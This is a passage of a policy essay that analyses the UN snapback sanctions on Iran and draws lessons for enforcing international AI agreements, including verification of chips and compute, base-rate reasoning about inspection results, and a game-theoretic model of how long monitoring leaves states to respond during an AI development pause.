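The notifying state must believe that a breach occurred, but it does not need a finding from inspectors. Under paragraph 13, it can stop the process by telling the Council before the thirty days end that the issue has been resolved. Paragraph 14 protects contracts that companies signed while trade was lawful, if the work is consistent with the deal and the resolutions. Without that protection, firms might have been reluctant to do business with Iran during the deal.

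Russia and China voted for this arrangement, although it deprived them of their veto. They had voted for each of the six earlier resolutions, so they knew which penalties might return. The arrangement was also temporary, since under paragraph 8 the whole resolution would expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal's adoption day. Under paragraph 27, the deal's provisions set no precedent for other states, which suggests that at least some members did not want the procedure used again.

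The same resolution has a second reverse vote, which attracted much less attention. A joint commission of the deal's participants reviewed proposals to sell Iran certain nuclear goods, and its recommendations took effect under paragraph 16 unless the Council rejected them within five working days. This default favoured trade with Iran, because a sale the commission had approved could go ahead if the Council did nothing.

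### The failed American attempt of 2020

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018. In August 2020 his administration nevertheless tried to use snapback, because the UN arms embargo on Iran was about to expire. It relied on paragraph 10 of the resolution, which names the United States among the participants.

According to Just Security, the Council's President refused to proceed because the United States was no longer a participant. Most other members agreed. In September, the United States declared that the sanctions were back in force, but other governments, including its European allies, did not apply them.

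The procedure worked in 2025 under the same paragraph 11 as in 2020. The difference was that in 2020 most members did not accept that the state sending the notice had the right to send it. A reverse vote shifts the argument from whether the accused deserves punishment to whether anyone has validly started the process. A drafter can narrow that argument by stating whether a party that has withdrawn from the agreement or breached it may still send a notice.

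### The European notice and the vote of 19 September 2025

Iran had been breaking the deal since 2019, the year after the United States withdrew. France, Germany and the United Kingdom waited until 28 August 2025 to notify the Council. By then they had little choice about timing, because if they had given notice after mid-September, the resolution would have expired before the thirty days were up.

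The snapback procedure took thirty days, but it began about six years after the violations did. The delay was partly deliberate, since the three European governments wanted to save the deal. Governments also could not use snapback to punish a small breach without ending the agreement, because paragraph 12 restores all six resolutions at once and paragraph 13 records Iran's warning that it would then stop performing its own commitments. Smaller penalties might have given the Europeans a response they could use in 2019 or 2020.

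The three governments also used the thirty days to bargain with Iran, but they reached no deal. They offered to extend the snapback deadline by six months if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its inspection obligations and dealt with its highly enriched uranium. *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (Davenport, 2025) reports that they said Iran "did not engage seriously". Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, claimed that he and France had made progress on a compromise but that France could not get American approval.

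On 19 September South Korea, as the Council's President, put the draft to continue sanctions relief to the vote. Mishra, in *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*, lists the votes:

| Vote on continuing sanctions relief | Members |
|---|---|
| For (4) | Algeria, China, Pakistan, Russia |
| Against (9) | Denmark, France, Greece, Panama, Sierra Leone, Slovenia, Somalia, United Kingdom, United States |
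| Abstaining (2) | Guyana, South Korea |

The draft fell five votes short. Suppose the Council had instead voted on a resolution to impose the same sanctions, and members had held to their positions. The resolution would have received nine votes, just enough to pass, but Russia and China would have vetoed it and the sanctions would not have been imposed.

On 26 September Russia and China tried to delay the sanctions with a second draft. It also won only four votes, according to TRT World's *EU confirms reimposition of Iran sanctions after UN move over nuclear programme*. The sanctions returned at 8 p.m. New York time on 27 September (midnight GMT). The UN restored 43 people and 78 organisations to its sanctions list, according to IANS's *UN confirms reactivation of sanctions on Iran*.

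Measured from the IAEA Board's finding of non-compliance on 12 June 2025, the delay before sanctions was about three and a half months, compared with fifteen months in 2005–06. This comparison slightly favours snapback, because the European notice cited breaches of the 2015 deal and did not depend on the Board's finding. Snapback also restored sanctions that the Council had adopted years before, so members did not have to negotiate exemptions.

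### Two permanent members refuse to recognise the result

Russia and China deny that snapback happened. They argue that the three European governments had lost the right to use it by breaking their own commitments. They say the old sanctions therefore ended permanently when Resolution 2231 expired in October 2025. Russia also told the Council that the Europeans had skipped the deal's procedure for settling disputes.

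Barbara Woodward, the British ambassador, replied that the resolution requires only a participant's notice. Her reading fits the text better, since paragraph 11 sets no other condition. The Russian complaint has some basis, because in 2023 the Europeans kept some sanctions that the deal required them to lift. But paragraph 11 does not require a participant to have complied with the deal before sending a notice, and the three governments, unlike the United States, had never left the deal.

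The way the sanctions returned made them easier to challenge. The Security Council did not formally determine that Iran had failed to perform its obligations, although Lassoued (2026) writes in *UN Security Council Revives Iran Sanctions* that it did. The Council failed to adopt a draft to continue the sanctions relief, so the sanctions returned automatically under the existing resolution. A reverse vote can therefore punish a state without a majority declaring it guilty. In this case nine members did vote to end the relief, but the rule did not require a majority to do so.

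Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning, so they obstructed the bodies that monitor them. The Council has a committee for the Iran sanctions, known as the 1737 Committee after the resolution that created it, and a panel of independent experts who investigate violations. Both were formally restored in September 2025.

Members could not agree on a chair for the committee. In a United Nations transcript, Russia's representative confirms that his country and China blocked the Council's programme of work for March 2026 and opposed agreement on the committee's report. By August the dispute had delayed the appointment of chairs across the Council's committees, including those unrelated to Iran, for eight months, and each month's President had to act as a caretaker, according to The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight month deadlock*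 (2026). Pakistan proposed separating the Iran committee from the others so that they could proceed with their work.

The panel had a similar problem, because the Council appoints its experts by consensus. *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (Nichols, 2026) reports that no panel sat during the first year of the restored sanctions. Diplomats cited in The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026) say that the UN Secretariat proposed eight candidates in April 2026 and that China and Russia rejected them.

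The panel's mandate also expired each year unless members voted to renew it. On 17 September 2026 eleven members voted for an extension, Pakistan and Somalia abstained, and Russia and China vetoed it. Russia had ended the North Korea panel with a veto in 2024. The committee survived because it has no fixed term, as The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly* points out, but it still had no chair.

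These obstructions closely resemble what happened at the WTO. In both cases negotiators reversed the vote on the penalty but left appointments to ordinary consensus, and governments that could no longer block the penalty blocked the appointments instead. But an empty Appellate Body can stop retaliation from being authorised, whereas the Iran sanctions remain legally binding without a panel, at least in the view of the governments that accept snapback. Britain insisted on this after the veto, in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts’ mandate, UN sanctions*, but conceded that losing the panel would make the Council's work harder.

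Russia and China have had less success where no veto applies. They objected to holding a Council meeting on Iran in March 2026 and lost the procedural vote 11 to 2, with two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*. They lost by the same margin on 27 October. The majority can keep Iran on the agenda, but holding a meeting does not get cargo inspected or shipments traced.

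### How far states apply the sanctions

The restored resolutions ban trade in conventional arms and in nuclear and missile goods, freeze the assets of listed people and organisations, and order Iran to stop enriching uranium. As with any UN sanctions, each government has to apply them itself.

The EU reimposed the UN measures at once and added its own, including a freeze on the assets of Iran's central bank. Britain announced measures within days. Lassoued notes that many countries in the Middle East and North Africa apply UN sanctions directly rather than through a sanctions system of their own. Snapback can have a real effect on banks and traders there, because before September 2025 they could often disregard American or European measures as foreign law.

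Russia and China are the obvious gaps in the embargo. According to The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026), the United States says it has information that Russia sent fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles to Iran in late 2025, after the embargo returned. The accusation comes from an interested government, and the panel that might have checked it does not exist.

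For the same reason, nobody can say with much confidence how many states comply. The League of Nations could count the governments that applied its embargo on Italy, but no UN panel can do the same for Iran. The United States now wants to set up a monitoring body outside the Council, as eleven governments did for North Korea in 2024. Such a body can publish evidence, but Russia and China will not treat it as impartial.

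The economic effect of snapback was probably small, because American sanctions had already driven most foreign companies out of Iran after 2018. Takeyh, in *The Ripple Effect of UN Sanctions on Iran's Nuclear Program*, describes the UN penalties as more about security than economics, and notes that China buys about 90% of Iran's oil exports. He adds that the resolutions authorise states to inspect cargo going to and from Iran, but it is unclear who will do so.

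### The lost inspections

Inspectors have seen very little of Iran's nuclear programme since the sanctions returned, but snapback is not the main cause. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of June 2025, after Israel and the United States began bombing nuclear sites. On 9 September Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on how to resume cooperation. Iran said it would suspend that agreement when the sanctions came back.

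It is hard to know what the Cairo agreement would have achieved, because the parties did not publish it and gave different accounts of it. Rafael Grossi, the agency's Director General, said it set out clear procedures for inspections, while Araghchi said the two sides still had to discuss access. The European governments objected that it gave no dates for visits to the bombed sites. The agency may have lost some inspections because of snapback, but perhaps not the most important ones.

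The only inspections on the ground since February 2026 have been at the Bushehr power station, according to a statement by the United States, France, Germany and Britain in Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*. A new war began at roughly the same time. The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end ‘stonewalling’ on nuclear site inspections* reported that the United States had been fighting Iran for nine months by November. Iran, Russia and China say that full inspections can return only when attacks and threats end. The four Western governments, citing Grossi, answer that no technical obstacle prevents visits to the damaged sites.

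As a result, the agency cannot account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Grossi told the Security Council on 27 October that Iran had still not provided the information or access needed to verify it (News, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access to verify*, 2026). The sanctions were supposed to press Iran to stop enrichment and open its sites, but after more than a year they had not secured that access.

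The reverse vote is still useful. It let France, Germany and Britain restore six Security Council resolutions in thirty days, although Russia and China, both permanent members, were opposed. A Council vote to restore the resolutions could not have passed against their opposition. But the three countries first had to decide to send the notice, and they could not make Russia or China apply the restored resolutions.

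Both conditions reduce the 97% in the opening calculation, which assumes that every government that favours punishment will formally demand it. If only one in five of those governments would send the notice, each of the five veto-holders has a 10% chance of starting the process, and the chance that at least one does falls to 41%. If the states whose trade matters then apply the sanctions half the time, the violator faces an effective penalty in about one case in five.

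## What verification must establish before a vote can succeed

How a government votes on sanctions depends partly on the evidence. Before it votes to punish Norland, it needs to know that a breach occurred and that Norland was responsible. It also needs evidence it can show to its parliament and the other members, from a source that Norland's allies cannot easily dismiss.

Governments often have only some of these things. An intelligence agency may be sure of a secret training run but unable to reveal how it knows. Anyone can examine a commercial satellite picture of a warehouse, but it doesn't show what the chips inside are computing. In Syria, two years passed between the report that somebody had used chlorine and the report that named the government.

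Responsibility can be unclear with AI too, because a company from one country can own chips in a second country and rent them to a customer in a third. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that even an agreement between the United States and China would depend on other states that host chips and cloud services. Drafters can settle much of this in advance by making each state responsible for every cluster on its territory, whoever owns or rents it. Inspectors would then only have to establish where the chips are.

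### What each method can show

| Method | What inspectors can learn | What stays open | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip declarations and counts | Whether declared chips are where they should be | Chips nobody declared, and what any chip computes | Counting is possible now; a full registry needs some engineering |
| On-site inspection | Undeclared chips, broken seals or refused access at a known site | Sites nobody has found | Possible now |
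| Remote detection | That a large facility exists | Its use, and most smaller facilities | In use |
| Checks on computation | Whether a declared cluster did the work its owner reported | Undeclared clusters | Mostly designs and early research |
| On-chip mechanisms | A chip's location, or how much it has computed | Chips without the mechanism | Location is close; secure metering needs years |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden sites, false declarations, the purpose of a project | Whether the witness is right | Could start within a year |

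The ratings draw partly on *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), which sorts 20 mechanisms into those governments could deploy now, those that need ordinary engineering, those that need research and those that are speculative. Ansari found that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are generally the least mature. The ratings are one engineer's reading of published work, and chip makers or intelligence agencies may be further ahead than they admit.

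The simplest verification method is to count AI chips. Each state declares its chips, and inspectors check the declaration against the chips in the racks and install cameras to detect removals. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think governments could begin at once if they let inspectors in. They prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres, because few companies make advanced chips and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites.

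The main gap is chips sold before the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace much of the rest but would still leave around a million chips unaccounted for. Norland's 4,000 chips would be 0.4% of that million.

Chips could also help prove their location. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within a thousandth of a second, the chip is no more than 150 kilometres from the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. He considers the software version close to ready, but a version that a hostile government could not tamper with needs more research.

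Of his six verification mechanisms, he rates only physical inspection as deployable today. It takes a lot of labour, and visiting inspectors cannot watch a site continuously. Governments have accepted something similar before. According to the forum post *If you can't trust then verify*, American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying any container large enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* claims that inspectors who could question staff and examine hardware would make a secret training run extremely hard. That is plausible for laboratories they can enter, but they would not detect a run at a site they don't know about.

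Satellites can help find a data centre if it is large enough. A facility with 10,000 H100s needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of about 2,000 square metres. Joshua Clymer's image classifier identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their 10-megawatt figure rests on this analysis alone. They do not think others can rule out even a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a government is actively hiding it. Electricity records are also ambiguous, because cryptocurrency mines draw heavy, steady power too. American officials have identified 137 such mines in the United States.

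Once inspectors know about a cluster, they must still find out what it has been doing. One approach is compute accounting, in which the owner keeps a register of the cluster's work and inspectors re-run a sample of it in a data centre that both sides trust. They then check that the unexplained hours are too few for a forbidden run. In a large cluster, even a small unexplained share could be enough for one. Suppose a state declares 100,000 H100s working at 40% of their rated speed. In a year they perform about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If inspectors verified 99% of that, the remaining 1% would still be enough for a run above a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP.

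Harack, Trager and colleagues judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* (Oxford, July 2025) that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but expected this to become possible after about five years of serious effort. One of their schemes would need special verification hardware in each data centre and a shared data centre where both sides could run checks without seeing each other's secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes one such piece of hardware, a gateway that would record a cluster's network traffic so that both parties could check it later. The gateway is still a schematic design, and the paper does not try to solve the problem of undeclared clusters.

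Software can already recognise AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic. In one set of tests it was right 95% of the time across ten kinds of model, according to Ansari. But the cloud operators were cooperating, and nobody has systematically tested the software against an owner who wants to mislead it.

Readings from meters built into the chips would be harder to falsify. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track its operations, but they were designed for finding faults, and an owner could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. An agreement signed in 2027 might therefore have to do without them until the early or mid-2030s. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about a separate secure processor that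 could be attached to existing chips, which they think could be designed and tested in under two years. Some versions of this hardware could also stop a computation, so they could be used for enforcement too.

Interviews and whistleblowers require no new technology, and they can reveal things that no meter records, such as why a company built a second data centre. Scher and Thiergart rate them as highly feasible within a year. Small sites employ few people, though, and so have fewer potential witnesses. A witness may also be mistaken or hold a grudge, and the accused government will say so. Testimony is therefore most useful when it leads inspectors to physical evidence.

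### Breaches that inspectors can see

The verification methods that work today mostly check objects and access. Inspectors can record that 300 declared chips are missing, that someone has broken a seal, or that guards turned them away at the gate. Inspectors can observe all of these breaches, but they would usually have to infer that a secret training run had taken place.

Observable breaches are easier to vote on than inferred ones because a foreign minister can understand the evidence without relying on an expert. Members can also agree on what happened while disagreeing about why. When a breach is inferred from evidence such as an electricity bill, a government that wants to avoid voting can always find another explanation, and some of these explanations will be reasonable.

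A drafter can therefore support a rule that inspectors cannot check directly by adding rules whose violation would be visible. In the MIRI draft, a ban on undeclared clusters supports the ban on secret training in this way. Seals and protective enclosures can serve the same purpose for declared chips. Ansari argues that such hardware need not be unbreakable, as long as an attack on it leaves evidence. If the agreement makes a broken enclosure a violation in itself, inspectors do not have to establish what the chip computed afterwards.

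An observable breach may still have an innocent cause, or at least a different cause from the one everyone suspects. Chips fail and clerks lose records. Even a deliberate refusal to cooperate with inspectors can mislead, as it did in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections because it feared that the United States would use the findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it was hiding weapons programmes. Other governments never received the reassurance they wanted, and this contributed to the war of 2003.

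A council should therefore punish a state that refuses an inspection only for the refusal. It can demand access and impose a moderate penalty until the state grants it. If the council treats the refusal as proof of a secret training run, it brings back the uncertainty that the simpler rule was supposed to avoid, and may punish the state for something it did not do.

### How much one positive test is worth

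Suppose that before any test there is a 5% chance that a state like Norland is violating the agreement. Inspectors have a test that catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of compliant states. If the test comes back positive, the chance that Norland is violating the agreement is about 46%, which is lower than many people would expect.

Of 1,000 such cases, 50 involve a violation, and the test catches 40 of them. It also wrongly flags, on average, 47.5 of the 950 compliant cases. Of the 87.5 positive results, then, only 40, or 46%, are real violations. The test is right most of the time, but violations are rare enough that false alarms outnumber the violations it catches.

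A second independent test of the same quality would again flag 32 of the 40 real violators, but only about 2.4 of the 47.5 innocent cases. Among cases flagged twice, the chance of a real breach would be 32 out of 34.4, or about 93%. If the second test came back negative, the chance would fall to 15%.

Honest governments can still disagree after seeing the same test result, partly because they start from different beliefs. Before the test, an ally that has worked with Norland for decades might put the chance of a violation at 1%, while a rival might put it at 20%.

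| Chance of a violation before testing | After one positive test | After two independent positive tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 72% |
| 5% | 46% | 93% |
| 20% | 80% | 98% |

Governments acting in good faith may also disagree about how bad each kind of mistake would be. If a government thinks that punishing an innocent state is *k* times as bad as letting a violator go, it should vote for punishment only when the chance of guilt is above *k*/(1 + *k*). This threshold is 50% when the two errors are equally bad and 80% when wrongful punishment is four times as bad. A government that initially put the chance of guilt at 5% should vote no at either threshold after one positive test, and yes at both after two. The sceptical ally, which puts the chance at 72% after two tests, would vote yes at the 50% threshold and no at the 80% threshold.

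The second test helps this much only if it is independent, meaning that whatever causes false positives in one test does not tend to cause them in the other. If the first test measures a building's heat and the second its electricity use, a cryptocurrency mine could trigger both. If an innocent site that has set off the first test has a 50% chance of also setting off the second, two positive results raise the chance of a real breach to only 57%. A chip count or an engineer's testimony would add much more, because a cryptocurrency mine would not normally produce a false positive in either. For the same reason, members should ask where each piece of evidence came from. Three governments that announce the same suspicion may all be relying on one intelligence report.

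Reducing false alarms also does more to persuade voters than catching more violations. If the test in the example caught every violation but still wrongly flagged 5% of compliant states, a positive result would mean a 51% chance of a breach. If it still caught only 80% of violations but wrongly flagged only 1% of compliant states, the chance would be 81%. Most published work on verification concerns how to catch more violators. Ansari found no published study that measures how often power monitoring wrongly identifies a training run, so no council could yet do this calculation for that method with real numbers.

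Coe and Vaynman's formal model of arms control assumes that monitoring can miss a violation but never reports one that did not occur, so a single positive signal proves a violation. This assumption is reasonable when inspectors find a locked gate or an undeclared rack of chips, but much less so when they infer a violation from electricity use.

Remote detection is better for choosing where to inspect than for deciding whom to punish. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres that draw more than 0.1 megawatts. A screening test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag between 500 and 1,500 of them even if all of them complied, so a council could not use the resulting list to justify sanctions.

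However, requiring two positive tests lets more violators escape a finding: 18 of the 50 in the example, instead of 10. It also takes longer, and time may be scarcer than evidence if the training run is already under way.

### Who should issue the finding

The government most likely to discover a secret training run is probably a rival with a large intelligence service. It is also the one that others are least likely to believe. Even if it has good evidence, it may not want to publish a photograph or an intercepted message, because doing so can show the accused how to avoid detection next time. Political scientists call this a disclosure dilemma. Coe and Vaynman note that publicising one state's cheating may also weaken other states' reasons to comply.

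One way around the dilemma is to use secret intelligence only as a tip. The rival tells the inspectors where to look, and they collect their own evidence at the site, which they can show to everybody. This works if the inspectors can act without first winning a vote and arrive before the accused has cleared the building. It fails if the council has to approve the visit by consensus, as in the MIRI draft.

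Daley describes a suitable body, a technical secretariat that the parties govern together. Laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters would have to keep tamper-evident records. The secretariat would compare these records with lists of chips and ask for access if it found a discrepancy. The parties would also agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what consequences follow.

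Even a good secretariat cannot decide how much doubt is acceptable. Daley gives the example of the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963, when instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year on its territory, and the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty that government would accept, not a seismologist's finding. They could not agree, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

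The finding should therefore have two parts. Inspectors should report what they found, how they found it and how confident they are, for example that they counted 4,000 undeclared H100s on a certain date. The agreement's rules, or a body that applies them, should then determine whether those facts amount to a breach. This would spare inspectors some of the pressure that Mohamed ElBaradei faced over a single word in 2003. The division works best for observable breaches, because drafters can write a rule about undeclared chips in advance but can hardly foresee every pattern of indirect evidence.

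Allies of the accused will look for reasons to reject the report whatever it contains. The secretariat can give them fewer reasons by sending mixed teams, letting the accused reply, and having laboratories in several countries check copies of the same data. It also needs a permanent mandate, as the fate of the investigators in Syria showed. Chinese and Western researchers have begun to work on these questions together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) draws on past cooperation between the two countries to examine how far they could verify AI commitments. A method that experts from both countries had helped design would be harder for either government to dismiss, though neither has adopted one.

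### What inspections cost the inspected state

States rarely agree to the most intrusive inspections, even if the extra evidence would make a vote easier. Coe and Vaynman explain why. An inspector who confirms that a base contains no forbidden weapons also learns the layout of the base, which would help an attacker. The monitored state has to reveal enough to prove that it is complying, but not so much that the other side gains a military advantage. Sometimes no level of access meets both conditions, and then there is no agreement.

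Their model gives a condition for a deal that relies only on spies, satellites and other methods that need no cooperation. In simplified form, leaving out the discounting of future gains, the deal holds if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects the effort in that period if it has not yet succeeded. S is the total value of the deal compared with its collapse, G is what the cheater gains by succeeding rather than being caught and punished, and k is the cost of the effort. The left side is the cheater's expected loss, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

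With λ = 0.1, S = 10 and k = 1, the deal holds at G = 40 as long as the other side detects at least 22% of secret efforts in each period. The required detection rate rises to 67% at G = 80, and at G = 120 the deal fails even with perfect detection. A government that expects a secret AI system to bring it a lasting advantage over its rivals might well be in this last position. Daley similarly notes that a leader who expects a decisive advantage has little reason to join even a system of mutual warning.

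In the middle range, outside methods may fall short and the parties would need inspections, which raise a security problem. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its armed forces because they would have exposed its weaknesses, while France would not accept limits without inspections. Limits on large warships were more successful because spies could check them without anyone's permission. During the Cold War, according to Coe and Vaynman, most agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own. The three rivalries they studied, including the one with Iraq, account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries.

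AI is hard to verify because other governments can see large data centres from above but not what happens inside them. The same buildings may hold military projects, trade secrets and models that a visitor could try to steal. Harack and colleagues assume that intelligence agencies and armed forces will use AI for sensitive work and that a treaty may have to cover that work anyway. Their shared data centre is meant to let one side check a claim about the other's training run without seeing the model or the data. Daley is less optimistic. He argues that better analytical tools would help inspectors detect violations but would also help them infer secrets from whatever they collect.

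For now, the evidence that persuades voters most easily is also among the least revealing. An inspector can count chips or check a seal without reading any code. But a list of a country's largest clusters and their exact locations would help anyone planning to destroy them, and the MIRI draft expressly allows such attacks. So a state that fears a Protective Action may refuse even a chip count.

### When the real obstacle is political

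A sceptic could accept all of this and still object that governments fail to punish violations because they do not want to, and that better evidence will not change their minds. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes the related point that, for treaties in general, both sides have to be seriously open to an agreement before anyone worries about how to enforce it. The recent understanding between Trump and Xi on military AI is not encouraging in this respect, since neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes.

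The sceptic's objection is too broad, because a council's reluctant members usually have different reasons for holding back. It does fit the Syrian case, where Russia's opposition hardened as the evidence grew stronger. The motion against Norland won five of the seven votes it needed, and two members abstained. If those two had honest doubts after one positive test, a second, independent positive result could persuade them, and the sanctions would pass with exactly seven votes even if the three opponents still voted against. If they abstained because Norland sells them gas, more tests would not change their votes.

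Better verification therefore removes doubt as an excuse for inaction, but it doesn't make members willing to act. Before paying for more inspectors, a drafter should work out whether the members with the deciding votes really doubt the evidence.

Strong evidence can also help when the vote fails. A supplier that wants to stop selling chips to Norland unilaterally must justify this to its companies and courts, and a public report from inspectors would help it more than a secret briefing. Governments may also be more willing to sign an agreement if they expect to learn of a breach in time. Harack and colleagues credit new ways of verifying missiles with helping to make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces possible. That treaty contained no penalties, so each side had to rely on being able to detect a violation and respond without waiting for a council.

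## Calculating whether there is time for a collective decision

Repeating a test, hearing the accused and negotiating a draft all take time, and the accused may be using that time to finish its project. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has a model of a pause in AI development that helps to estimate how much time a council would have. The model does not include a council, so it estimates the total time available for any response, including the time needed for a vote.

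### The four outcomes of a pause

In the model, a leading country and a follower six months behind agree to stop making their AI more capable while they continue safety research. Each can keep to the pause or secretly advance. Gan gives both countries the same payoffs:

| What the country does | What its rival does | Payoff to the country |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 2.5 |
| Advances | Pauses and never responds | 3.2 |
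| Advances | Advances | 1.0 |
| Pauses and never responds | Advances | 0.6 |

These payoffs come from a few assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and control over the most advanced AI is worth another 4, which the countries share equally unless one breaks out alone. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. Cooperation is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and an unanswered breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 to the country that breaks out.

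Without monitoring, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by advancing, getting 3.2 rather than 2.5 if the other holds back and 1.0 rather than 0.6 if the other advances. Both therefore advance and get 1.0, although both would prefer the 2.5 they would get if both held back.

Monitoring helps because it gives the injured country a chance to respond. If that country learns of the breakout in time, it restarts its own programme, because it gets 1.0 from racing and only 0.6 from waiting. The cheater then gets 1.0 instead of 3.2.

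### How much monitoring an agreement needs and can afford

Gan uses *m* for the average number of findings a month that monitoring would produce while a secret programme is running. If *m* is 0.05, inspectors take 20 months on average to discover the programme, but because findings arrive at random, they might discover it in the first week or the fourth year. The chance of at least one finding within *w* months is 1 − e^(−mw).

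A successful cheater gets 3.2, which is 0.7 more than it would get by cooperating (2.5). If the other side responds in time, the cheater gets only 1.0, which is 2.2 less than if it had succeeded. Cheating is therefore no longer worthwhile once the chance of a timely finding reaches 0.7/2.2, or 31.8%. For a response window of *w* months, this requires *m* to be at least 0.383/*w*. Unlike in the earlier calculation for Norland, the chance of detection depends on how long inspectors have.

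The other limit is how much each country is willing to give up. Each gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, and in the model each gives up 27 per unit of *m*. Neither will therefore accept more than 1.5/27 = 0.0556 findings a month, or one every 18 months on average.

The two limits meet at 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If the countries have less time than that to respond, the monitoring needed to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth to them.

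Deterrence in this sense offers limited protection. At the start of the pause the window is 12 months, so 0.0319 findings a month are enough to deter a breakout. At that rate, inspectors would need 31 months on average to discover a secret programme, and 68% of breakouts would succeed. A government that calculates as the model does would not try, but one that miscalculates, or wants control more than Gan assumes, would probably succeed. To hold the success rate to 10%, inspectors would have to produce 0.19 findings a month, about three and a half times what the parties would pay for.

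Nobody knows how often real inspectors could make a finding. One every 18 months may be optimistic for the large hidden sites that Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out, especially since they considered only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or sovereignty obstacles.

### Why the window gets shorter

The follower starts six months behind but needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped, because its progress slows as the gap narrows. Early on, most of its progress (81% in Gan's calibration) comes from diffusion, or picking up what the leader has already discovered. Later there is less left to pick up, and the follower has to cover the rest through its own slower research.

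If the diffusion rate and the follower's research speed were both constant, the follower would catch up in ln(1 + *u*)/*δ* months. Here *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and *u* is how many times faster diffusion is than the follower's own research at the start. With *u* at 3.9 and *δ* at about 13%, catching up takes roughly 12 months. In the full model, research also speeds up as AI improves.

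The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are based on AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from a research group that publishes AI forecasts. The paper puts the American lead over China at 4 to 8 months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Both figures are judgements by the group's staff, who do not claim to have measured them.

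During the pause neither country's AI improves, but both keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. Extra compute brings diminishing returns, so each country's capacity for research doubles only once a year. A secret programme that starts late in the pause needs the same amount of progress as one that starts early, but makes it faster. The follower's catch-up time falls to 8.61 months if it starts at month 12 and 5.74 months if it starts at month 24.

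A fixed inspection standard can therefore become useless even if inspectors always meet it. Suppose the agreement promises to detect any secret programme within a year, which is soon enough at the start of the pause. If the follower begins cheating at month 12 and inspectors discover it ten months later, they have met the standard, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before the discovery.

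On these assumptions, and if the injured country can restart as soon as it learns of the breach, cooperation can last until month 18.9, when the window falls to 6.89 months. If restarting takes one month, cooperation can last only until month 14.8, and if it takes two, until month 10.9. Each month of delay shortens the life of the agreement by about four months. Plan A, the AI Futures Project scenario that Gan uses as a test case, has a five-year pause. A critique of it, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan contains no actual decision procedures.

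### Adding a vote

In Gan's model, the injured country can respond without anyone's permission. Suppose instead that it may respond only if a council votes to allow it, and that it abides by the vote. The calculations for this case extend the model and are not Gan's.

Let *v* be the decision delay, which includes the vote and the work of restarting. A finding is now useful only if it arrives in the first *w* − *v* months, because after that there is too little time to act. If the vote is certain to succeed, the longest tolerable delay is the window minus 6.89 months.

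When the vote succeeds only with probability *q*, the condition for deterrence becomes

q × (1 − e^(−m(w − v))) ≥ 0.318

The most the parties will pay for monitoring does not change, because countries that comply get the same benefit from the agreement whether or not the council would ever vote. With *m* at that maximum, the longest tolerable delays are:

| Month of the pause | Follower's window (months) | Vote certain | Vote 90% likely | Vote 80% likely | Vote 70% likely |
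|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
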